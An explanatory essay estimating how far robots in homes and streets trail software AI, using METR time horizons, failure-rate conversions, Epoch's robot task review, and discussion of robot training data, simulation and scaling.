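# Will robots in uncontrolled places lag behind AI in data centres, and by how long?

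## How large the gap is: task length and failure rate

Software AI is AI whose inputs, actions and results are all digital, such as a model that fixes programs or answers exam questions. It has advanced faster than robots that must work in uncontrolled settings, such as homes and public streets, which nobody has arranged for them. Robots have done better in controlled settings, such as factories and warehouses, where people arrange the objects and the layout to suit the machine. How many years robots trail software AI depends on the milestone. A capability lag is a delay in reaching a given level of skill, and a deployment lag is a delay in coming into regular use.

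To estimate a capability lag, we need a measure of skill that fits both software and robots. The closest is the time horizon, which rates an AI by the length of the tasks it can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed it for software work in early 2025 and extended it to driving a few months later. For machines that run continuously, the time between failures is a more natural measure. A short formula converts one measure into the other, though some meaning is lost.

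### Time horizons for software

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. An AI usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, according to METR's running tracker of these scores, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon therefore indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI can run unattended.

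To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It then gives each task to the model six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where h is the 50% horizon and β is a slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's average slope on its own tasks is roughly 0.6, which makes that factor about 1.8. On such a curve the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a two-hundredth. That last figure is pure extrapolation. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few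 broken ones could swing the result.

In its January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These values are approximate, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that affected its measurements, and the interval around Opus 4.5 already ran from 170 to 729 minutes before the correction.

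On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long. The January suite had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evidence in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

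The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis accounting for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was within this easier range, but the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 was entirely above it.

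A bigger correction comes from measuring AI on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, AI agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. That puts their 50% horizon on this work at about two hours, against 16 or more on METR's benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a stricter 80% success level and gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark extrapolations overshoot those figures by factors of 33 and 41, respectively. Comparing a robot in a real kitchen with an AI on a tidy coding test therefore overstates the gap, probably by a lot.

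### Stretching the measure to other work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the time-horizon measure beyond software. METR ran almost no new experiments. It picked nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some way of estimating how long a person would need for the tasks.

The estimates of how long people take vary in quality. METR mostly had timed attempts at its own tasks, and it used estimates from two experts per question for a set of graduate-level science questions. For competition mathematics, Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For programming puzzles, he used his typical times when preparing for job interviews, which were 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard puzzles. For OSWorld, in which an AI operates an ordinary computer using the screen and mouse,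 METR took the length of recorded human demonstrations and scaled it up to allow for people's failures.

Most public leaderboards give only one overall percentage per model, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope. In those cases METR assumed the slope of 0.6 from its own suite and solved for the horizon that reproduces the score. Where it had scores by difficulty level, it fitted both. It dropped a benchmark from the main comparison if most models had a slope under 0.25 on it, meaning that doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This rule excluded questions about videos, because models did about as well on long clips as on short ones.

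Software, mathematics and science questions had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. Driving improved much more slowly, with the horizon for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a driver must supervise, doubling about every 20 months. METR saw no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

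Computer use trailed by a factor of 40 to 100, or five to seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a capability lag of about two years, which is also METR's estimate. The lag stays at two years as long as the growth rates match. Driving has a lower growth rate, so its lag lengthens as the target rises.

The computer-use failures partly resemble the robot's problem. METR cites OSWorld, which reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of sampled failures. The AI had often planned the right steps but clicked in the wrong place.

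### From failure rate to time horizon

METR treated an hour of driving without a disengagement (when the system hands over control or the driver takes it) as success at an hour-long task. It had only the average distance between disengagements, with no scores on separate tasks to fit a curve to, so it calculated the time horizon by assuming that failures occur at a constant rate.

Call the mean time between failures m. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute, whatever has gone before, the chance of getting through a stretch of length t without one is

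p(t) = exp(−t / m)

Setting p to the success rate required and solving for t gives

t = −m · ln p

For a success rate of one half, −ln(0.5) is 0.693, so the 50% horizon is 0.693 times the mean time between failures. METR converted miles to time by assuming that a car drives equal distances in the city at 30 miles an hour and on the highway at 60. A car that goes 100 miles between disengagements therefore spends 100 minutes on 50 city miles and 50 minutes on 50 highway miles. Its mean time between failures is two and a half hours, and its 50% horizon is about 1.7 hours.

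A machine that averages ten hours between failures has a 50% horizon of 6.9 hours, most of a working day. If the same machine must succeed 99% of the time, its horizon falls to 10 × 0.01005 hours, or about six minutes.

| Success rate required | Constant failure rate, 10 hours between failures | METR's logistic curve with the same 50% horizon and a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 hours | 6.9 hours |
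| 80% | 2.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 36 seconds | 9 seconds |

The right-hand column falls faster because the logistic curve allows for some failures even on very short tasks. It is unsettled which curve fits AI better. METR credits the philosopher Toby Ord with observing that the exponential curve follows if a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. On either curve, a 50% horizon is a poor guide to a job in which one failure in a hundred is too many. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* also points out that the horizon for software tasks depends strongly on the reliability required. Robots' work requires high reliability more often, because a failed program can usually be run again, while a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the damage.

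By the same formula, a robot needs a mean time between failures of about 100 hours to have a 99% chance of working for one hour without a failure, and about 800 hours to have the same chance over an eight-hour shift.

### What the doubling time does

If the doubling time is D, improving by a factor of G takes D × log₂ G. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is 40 months, or a little over three years, if each doubling takes four months, and 200 months, or nearly 17 years, if each takes 20 months.

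If a software AI and a driving system start at the same level and keep improving at those two rates, the driving system would fall another 16 months behind with each doubling. The capability lag would be 16 months at twice the starting level and about 13 years at a thousand times that level. An estimate of the lag would then need to specify the level of performance it refers to.

METR's own outlook in July 2025 was more hopeful. It thought that even in domains where AI could then stand in for people only for seconds to minutes, horizons might reach days to weeks within five years. At driving's rate of 0.6 doublings a year, horizons would double three times in five years, an eightfold gain. At three doublings a year, they would double fifteen times and grow by a factor of more than 30,000. Improvement would have to be close to the software rate, much faster than it was in driving, for METR's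 outlook to prove right.

### How much weight the driving figure bears

The 20-month figure is the only growth rate for a physical machine in METR's results, and it is based on thin data. The distances come from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two third-party apps used by owners. METR acknowledges that owners may switch the system on mainly where they expect it to work well. Owners also choose when to take over, so the number of takeovers can change because drivers become more trusting or more nervous, even if the car stays the same.

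METR considered the absence of Waymo the more serious flaw. Waymo runs taxis with no driver on board, and METR judged it probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the figures needed for the calculation. The 20-month figure therefore describes only Tesla's consumer product, and METR's data do not show whether Waymo has improved faster or slower.

The series also ends in mid-2025. A system that improves at 0.6 doublings a year completes fewer than two doublings in three years, so one good or bad software release can change the slope considerably. Driving is also a navigation task (moving through a space), so it provides little evidence about manipulation (grasping, assembling and otherwise using objects). The study's appendix lists RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks, using the length of the demonstrations as a proxy for human time, but METR's written results don't include a trend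 for it.

Under the definition in METR's tracker, a long task must be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, a ten-hour drive seems closer to many short tasks than to one ten-hour task. A software horizon measures how difficult a job the AI can manage, while a driving horizon measures how long it keeps doing a job it can already do.

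The levels are therefore hard to compare, but we can still compare rates of improvement by how quickly failures become rarer on a fixed task. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, the odds of failure at a given software task halve with every 1.16 doublings of the horizon, or about every four and a half months. On a short drive of fixed length, the odds of failure halve as the time between failures doubles, which happens every 20 months. Software still improves more than four times as fast. The objection about tasks means we can't claim that a car has a horizon of so many hours, but most of the difference in speed remains.

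Task selection accounts for some of that difference, though. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks take few resources to run and score and are therefore easy to train on. It also suspects that researchers build benchmarks where they foresee quick progress. The Tesla data, for all their faults, come from real roads. A like-for-like comparison would use something like OpenAI's research tasks. On those that take two to four hours, the odds of success rose about 2.9-fold from March to October 2026. That is still much faster than Tesla's rate of improvement, but it covers only one company and seven months.

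Cost is a major reason not to measure a time horizon for robots directly. A coding benchmark can run a thousand attempts in a day or so, while every robot trial needs a machine, a room and someone to put the objects back. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes one way around this, a tournament in which robot control systems compete and earn chess-style ratings. RoboArena, a community-run service, works this way. Ratings show cheaply which system is better, but they don't give the failure rate of the best one, which the formula needs.

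### What robots could do in early 2026

For manipulation, the evidence shows which tasks robots can do. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, covers 14 tasks in industry, in homes and in navigation. For each task, it takes the best robot of any shape and reviews the public evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which means coping with new objects and places. It leaves out robots that follow a script or have a person steering them, which excludes most industrial robots now at work. It puts each task in one of five categories, from "early research stage", where robots have shown only fragments of the task, to "production deployment", where they do it commercially and are worth what they cost.

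| Task | Epoch's category, February 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable, by roboticists' estimates |
| Navigate underwater | Production deployment | Several years of commercial use |
| Carry a person through a large building | Pilot deployment | Wheelchairs at Narita Airport, perhaps on fixed routes |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Paying customers in small zones of a few cities |
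| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% accuracy in an uncut hour |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | No robot has tried the whole task |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Three to five times slower than people |
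| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and water on the leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Separate parts, never the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot has closed the bag |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | One type of plank; a person drives the screws |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | People peel and cut the ingredients |

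All three navigation tasks had reached at least a pilot. Of the 11 that involve handling objects, only one had left the laboratory on Epoch's scale, and it takes place in a warehouse, a controlled setting with a known layout. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to tolerance for error. Being ten centimetres off is harmless when a robot is crossing a room, but not when it is reaching for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and skills learned in simulation transfer to it more reliably.

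Autonomous vehicles inspect pipes and cables on the seabed as a commercial service, so robots can evidently work in a place that hasn't been prepared for them. They struggle when the surroundings vary and the work also needs precision, and most household chores involve both.

Rivière and Denain regard transfer to new tasks and places as the main bottleneck in manipulation. Most demonstrations show a robot trained on one task in one place, and they advise readers to assume no transfer unless someone has shown it. Laundry and tidying are the exceptions, where robots have had some success in homes that weren't in their training data. They are less worried about speed, because although robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, a warehouse robot can work 20 hours a day and a household robot can work while its owner is out.

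Some of the reliability figures rest on weak evidence. The warehouse figure comes from interviews. The underwater vehicles have no official figure, so the review infers a reliability "well above 99%" from customers' continued use of them. That inference is reasonable, but it means the vehicles' category and their reliability figure are not independent evidence. Many of the laboratory results are based on videos that the manufacturers chose to release.

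The time horizon is awkward to apply to manual work, as one of the better-documented cases shows. DYNA Robotics ran a towel-and-napkin folding system for 24 hours without human intervention. It folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate. That means five bad folds, or one every five hours or so, which gives a 50% horizon of more than three hours of machine time under the constant-failure formula. By METR's rule about coherent tasks, however, the robot did a one-minute human task 850 times. Both readings are arithmetically correct, but the three-hour horizon is more relevant to someone running a laundry, while the repeated one-minute task is more informative for someone hoping for a household robot.

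The review covers a single point in time, so it doesn't show a growth rate, but there is some evidence that robot manipulation has been improving quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of hard manipulation challenges said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Within months, Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robots largely from human demonstrations, had done both using vision alone.

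But Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's average success rate across its attempts at these challenges at around 52%, in most cases after training on up to nine hours of data specific to the task. A 50% horizon is the length of task at which a system succeeds about half the time, so the length of these tasks gives a very rough horizon for dexterous work. If a person needs about a minute for such a task, which is a guess, METR's 16-hour ceiling is about a thousand times longer, or ten doublings away. The two hours or so that OpenAI's agents manage on real research is about seven doublings away. Seven doublings take a little over two years at the software rate and nearly twelve years at Tesla's.

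## Where a robot's training experience comes from

How fast robots improve depends partly on the available training data. Language models started with a huge stock of text, code and web pages that people had written for other purposes. According to *Teach and Grow* (2026), a robot needs a synchronised record of what its sensors picked up, how its joints moved, when the gripper made contact and what happened to the object. That record doesn't exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. The internet has many videos of people cooking, but they don't include measurements of the force the cook's fingers apply.

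### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which a group of robots and operators had collected in less than a year. At that pace, collecting a ChatGPT-sized training set for a robot would take about 100,000 years.

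The figure is plausible as a measure of text. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 13 trillion words in that time, roughly the size of a large language model's training set. But it is a poor guide to how much a robot needs, because it equates an hour of reading with an hour of movement. A robot that issues 100 movement commands a second issues 360,000 an hour, compared with the 15,000 words a reader takes in, but each command is almost the same as the one before.

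Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models because he considers their task much more complex (*Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, The Robot Report, 2025). People learn from far less data, although they also inherit abilities that evolved. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, equivalent to 13 years of continuous recording. The amount robots need could be thousands of times smaller than Goldberg's figure, or it could be larger.

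Computing power doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models were typically trained with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. To get this figure, it collected 26 models with at least one real-world manipulation test and kept the 14 that were among the five largest to date when they came out. It then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time, one for these models and one for frontier AI, and compared the lines at 6 August 2025.

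The 1% figure overstates robotics in one respect, because Epoch counted all the compute behind any network that affects the robot's actions, including earlier training on text and images. The largest robot-specific training run it could identify, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, used about 10²³ operations, roughly 1/5,000 as many as xAI's Grok 4. On the other hand, Epoch left out compute used to generate training data, and it omitted many models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute precisely enough. Many of the best manipulation systems come from laboratories that also build much larger models, so Epoch concluded that these laboratories lack ways to use more compute on robots, mainly because they don't have enough data. With enough data, robot training could grow a hundredfold without any new chips.

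### Demonstrations by remote control

In teleoperation, a person drives the robot through a task, often many times, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. Each run produces a short demonstration that pairs each view with the movement the operator chose. The training set for *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) includes 1.8 million of these demonstrations from 16 types of robot. They total 20,536 hours, an average of about 41 seconds each.

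Such collections are recent. In Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Karl Pertsch, a researcher at Berkeley and Stanford, recalls that the largest research datasets around 2023 held a few tens of hours. Pertsch helped 21 institutions pool their recordings into Open X-Embodiment, which has about 2,000 hours from 22 robot platforms. Pooling helped even across different machines. A robot with no Coke cans in its own data could pick one up after training on recordings from robots that had handled them.

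Most of those recordings came from laboratories. For DROID, a dataset within the same project, 50 collectors took robots into more realistic places on three continents, including students' homes. AgiBot, a company in Shanghai, built imitations of real places instead. According to Hindustan Times, its 3,000-square-metre "data factory" has purpose-built rooms for teleoperated robots, including a mock convenience store.

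Eight hours of teleoperation produce at most eight hours of data, and not all of it is good. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) notes that operators hesitate, move inefficiently and sometimes fail. They usually can't feel what the gripper touches, and they see the scene through a camera with a slight delay, so they move more slowly and less fluidly than someone using their own hands.

A more serious gap is that operators' successful demonstrations are least likely to include the events that decide whether a robot is useful, such as near collisions, unstable grasps and the mess that follows an earlier mistake. A robot trained only on smooth successes has no example to copy when an object slips. Most datasets also record little or nothing about touch. RH20T, which Hao-Shu Fang started in 2021, is an exception, with force, sound and touch readings for more than 110,000 sequences of tasks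 such as plugging in cables and cutting vegetables.

### People with sensors

Demonstrations are cheaper to collect without a robot. A person does the job directly, using a pair of handheld grippers fitted with cameras. The recording still pairs the camera images with the grippers' movements, and the worker needs little training.

Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors while they do their normal jobs, and may offer to pay an employee's entire salary if it finds the work interesting enough. It also runs a cleaning company whose cleaners wear sensors. The first three-hour clean is free because it records a home Asimov hasn't seen before, and later visits start at $10 an hour. The price difference is a rough measure of how much more new data is worth than repeated data.

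These recordings contain no commands to a robot's motors, and a human arm bends and reaches differently from a robot's. *UniWAM* (2026), a study of a network trained on both kinds of data, found that adding the same number of hours of first-person human video helped only once there were about 1,000 hours of robot data. Pertsch thinks human recordings are valuable but that teaching fine control still requires large amounts of robot data.

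Ordinary internet video is even harder to use. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people handling things. Software can track their hands approximately, but it can't yet recover exact finger movements in three dimensions from a flat image. Goldberg doesn't expect this problem to be solved in the foreseeable future.

### From recordings to a robot foundation model

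A robot foundation model is one large neural network, trained on many robots and tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes in detail how Xiaomi built one. The company started with a vision-language model, already trained on pictures and text, and attached a smaller network that produces short bursts of movement.

The first stage of training used more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, made in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoors. People would have taken far too long to label them, so software cut the recordings into clips of equal length and another AI model described how the grippers and objects changed in each clip. This took about two weeks. The robot model then learned to produce the movement that leads from the current image to the described outcome.

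It learned by removing noise from recorded movements. Call a recorded movement a and a random one ε. Training mixes the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

x = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε

The network receives x, τ, the image, the description and the position of the gripper, and predicts a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. When the robot is at work, it has no recorded movement to start from, so the program starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction in five equal steps.

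If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict the average movement will hit the cup. Starting from noise avoids this because the robot takes one path or the other, depending on the noise.

At this point the model had never controlled a robot. In a second stage, Xiaomi trained it on about 10,000 more hours of data, over 7,200 of them from Xiaomi's own robots. Xiaomi expressed every arm movement relative to the gripper's current position and aligned the axes across machines, so that "forward" meant the same for all of them. It also replaced most of the outcome descriptions with the kind of commands people give. Given under ten hours of examples per task on average, the finished model succeeded 75% of the time on four difficult new tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence.

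### Whether more data keeps helping

Developers of language models plan their training with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size N and its amount of training data D. The usual form is

L = L₀ + a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

where L₀ is an error that no amount of scale removes. *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that robot data break an assumption behind the formula. Successive moments of a robot's movement are so strongly correlated that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. The cost side is also incomplete, because compute figures leave out robot time, operators and the work of resetting the scene.

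Even so, robots have so far improved with more data. UniWAM's average completion of manipulation tasks outside its training data rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of robot data to 0.67 with 5,000 hours, or about 0.07 per doubling, with no sign of levelling off. Xiaomi trained copies of one model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of about 20,000 hours of data. Prediction error fell with each increase, and adding data helped more than enlarging the network.

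The boldest claim comes from Generalist AI, a robotics company, and rests on its own unreviewed results. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reported 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings, with over 10,000 more arriving each week. Networks with a billion parameters stopped improving as the data piled up, while those with six or seven billion continued. For the larger ones, Generalist fitted the error on a new task as

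L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D_c and α are constants. This formula has no L₀, so it implies that enough data would remove all error, which is unlikely to hold far beyond the range Generalist measured. L is also the error in predicting the next movement, and a small average error can hide the one bad movement that drops the box. Generalist did run blind comparisons on real robots, in which more pretraining led to more successes.

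Generalist AI's *GEN-1* followed in April 2026 with more than 500,000 hours of data. It clarified that the base models for both systems had used only recordings from wearable devices on people, and no robot data. The 270,000 hours, about 31 years, are therefore not directly comparable with Goldberg's one year of robot data. GEN-1 was trained on robot data only when it was being trained for a specific task, with about an hour of that data for each task.

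| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist's headline averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match these three tasks. The first two columns are good evidence that recordings of people can prepare a network for robot work. The step to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist also changed the training methods and added learning by trial. GEN-1's longest streaks on vacuums and boxes were a little over 200 successes without intervention. After a streak of 200, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks didn't reach 99%, and that others would need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

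In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* presented a model that can copy a task from one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The model succeeded 59% of the time across ten short, simple tasks, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. If these results hold up elsewhere, the shortage of data for each new task could ease well before anyone has 100,000 years of recordings.

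Generalist has published too little to make it possible to say, even roughly, how soon that total might arrive. Its dataset grew from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in five months. If that growth is exponential, the dataset doubles every five and a half months and would reach 100,000 years of data in about five years. If it grows by a steady 11,000 hours a week, close to the rate Generalist gave in November, it would take some 1,500 years. By the end of the exponential scenario, around 450,000 people would be wearing recording devices for 40 hours a week.

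### Learning by trial

A robot can also practise through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task, software scores the result, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The data include the failures that human demonstrators leave out. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such practice can improve a general model across many tasks at once, including tasks it never practised.

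Their model repeatedly attempted a range of tasks, and the results were pooled. In the simplest method, it trained further on its own successes. The alternatives used a second network, called a critic, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The critic learns by comparing its estimate for an action with the sum of the reward that followed and its estimate for the robot's new situation. The robot can then generate several candidate movements and carry out the one the critic scores highest, or training can adjust the model to produce high-scoring movements.

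When the practice tasks were varied enough, all the methods led to some improvement on unfamiliar tasks. Using the critic made the improvement substantially larger, and retraining the model with the critic worked best. Both the number of different tasks and how much their solutions differed mattered.

The model had to succeed at least sometimes before practice could help, and the new tasks had to be related to the old ones. Korniak and colleagues also ran their comparisons in simulation, where nobody has to reset the scene between attempts.

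### Simulation and the blind gymnast

A simulator needs models of the robot's body and its surroundings, rules of physics, and a score for the task. It can then run as many attempts as the computers allow and record every force exactly. Its weakness is the simulation gap, the loss of performance when a skill learned in simulation is tried on a real machine.

A common remedy is to randomise the simulated conditions. The program changes friction, weights, lighting and delays between attempts, in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range the robot has practised. This works for differences that a programmer can list and vary.

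Humanoid robots can do backflips and kung-fu routines largely thanks to training in simulation, but these feats are little evidence that they could clear a table. Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. The robot performs a practised routine as if blindfolded, and falls over when a kerb or a small child gets in the way.

A backflip depends mostly on the robot's own body, whose weights and motors the manufacturer knows, and on brief contact with a flat floor, while picking up a glass also depends on the glass. According to Goldberg, a simulator would have to reproduce contacts between edges that change from moment to moment, tiny deformations, and friction that varies with microscopic features of the surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make the gripper drop the glass.

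Even acrobatics learned in simulation need some correction on a real robot. ASAP, a method from NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University, trains a second network on the differences between the simulated and real movements and uses it to adjust for them. The Decoder's *Nvidia researchers demonstrate significant progress in robot training* describes a Unitree G1 humanoid making forward jumps of more than a metre after this correction. ASAP only has to correct for the robot's own body, whereas training for kitchen work would also have to account for hundreds of objects, each with its own weight and surface.

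*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) shows how much variety a simulator can provide. Its 2,500 simulated kitchens combine the floor plans of 50 American homes, copied from property listings, with 50 styles of fittings. People teleoperated a simulated robot through 300 tasks, 100 times each. For 60 basic tasks, software then varied those demonstrations to produce 10,000 per task, or 1,615 hours in all.

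The best of four models trained on the human demonstrations succeeded in 43% of basic tasks, 9.6% of multi-step tasks it had practised and 4.4% of multi-step tasks it hadn't. The tests took place inside the simulator, so differences between simulation and reality didn't cause the failures. Models are improving quickly on the benchmark, where Xiaomi later reported 57.4%, up from a previous best of 46.6%. But even if a simulated kitchen had perfect physics, models would still have a lot to learn.

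Generalist used simulation differently with GEN-1.5. It recorded a demonstration in a simulator and gave it to the model as an example. The real robot then did the task, although the model's pretraining had included no simulated data. The demonstration only had to show what to do, and the model already had experience of real contact. Generalist claims this result for only some tasks.

### World models

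Developers can train a network to predict how a scene will change after an action, instead of writing the physics by hand. The network learns from recordings of actions and their results, then produces something like an interactive video in which a robot can practise. Wayve and Waymo already use these networks, called world models, to train driverless cars for bizarre situations that a real car might meet only once in years of driving.

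World models capture clutter and variety that nobody would program by hand, but they do badly on situations outside their training data. A model trained on few examples of wet plates slipping has little basis for predicting how one slips. Developers can therefore use world models to generate many variations of real-world recordings, but they still need the recordings.

Some of the compute behind a robot model can also go into training the world models that generate its data. NVIDIA's Cosmos world models supplied training data for its GR00T-N1 robot model, and Epoch estimates that the largest Cosmos model took about 20 times as much compute to train as GR00T-N1 itself. Epoch's 1% comparison doesn't include the compute used to train Cosmos.

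### What 10,000 robots at work would collect

Robots that customers pay for can collect data while they work. Goldberg's example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort parcels in warehouses and postal facilities. Each machine drops a parcel a few times an hour, and people help out. In four years these machines sorted over 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, which Ambi used to improve sorting and to develop a stacking robot. Most industrial robots don't supply this kind of data, because they repeat one movement all day and hardly anyone saves what they record.

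Suppose 10,000 robots each record 16 hours a day:

10,000 × 16 × 365 = 58.4 million hours a year

The fleet would gather about 6,700 years of experience every year. At that rate, it would match Goldberg's figure for all of YouTube in a little over five years and reach 100,000 years of experience in fifteen. One Californian robotics executive expects a fleet of this size to gather data much faster than YouTube adds videos.

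Much of it would be repetition, however. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which n observations from one place resemble each other with an average correlation ρ. They are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. The analogy with training is loose, but it shows the size of the effect. A robot that stays in one home for a year records 5,840 hours. If ρ is 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration, those hours are worth 98 independent ones, and the first week alone provides 53. The whole fleet's 58 million hours shrink to about one million. If each robot moved to a different home every week, the same fleet would collect the equivalent of nearly 28 million.

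Repetition is still useful for learning about rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 hours would happen to the fleet about 58,000 times a year, far more often than anyone could stage it. The fleet would be more efficient at finding out what goes wrong in familiar kitchens than at discovering new kinds of kitchen.

All this assumes that somebody wants to keep 10,000 robots running, which is a separate question from how quickly companies could build them. Remote operators could handle the tasks that the robots' software can't yet do. Pertsch expects the cost of data to fall rapidly once the robots earn money while recording it.

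### Scale first or engineering first

Roboticists disagree about how to get to that point. In May 2025 their largest conference closed with a formal debate on whether data will solve robotics. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. One camp expects large networks trained on large datasets to be enough, as they largely were for language. The other wants to keep established engineering methods, with explicit models of geometry and physics.

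Goldberg is in the second camp but accepts much of the first camp's argument. He expects networks trained end to end to overtake engineered systems eventually, though not within ten years. In the meantime he wants to combine the two. An engineered system is made of modules, such as a path planner for the arm and a filter for sensor noise, which engineers can test, repair or replace separately. This makes it easier to reach the reliability customers pay for, and the working robots then collect the data that the large networks need. He credits this combination for Ambi's success and has heard the same about Waymo.

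His commercial interest in Ambi doesn't make his argument wrong, and Generalist has at least as much at stake in the opposite view. His arithmetic is already weaker, because within eight months of his article one company claimed to have 57 years of recordings, collected without robots. His case for engineering has held up better, because GEN-1's best results are on a few repetitive tasks, and neither of his examples, parcels and taxis, relies on learning from data alone.

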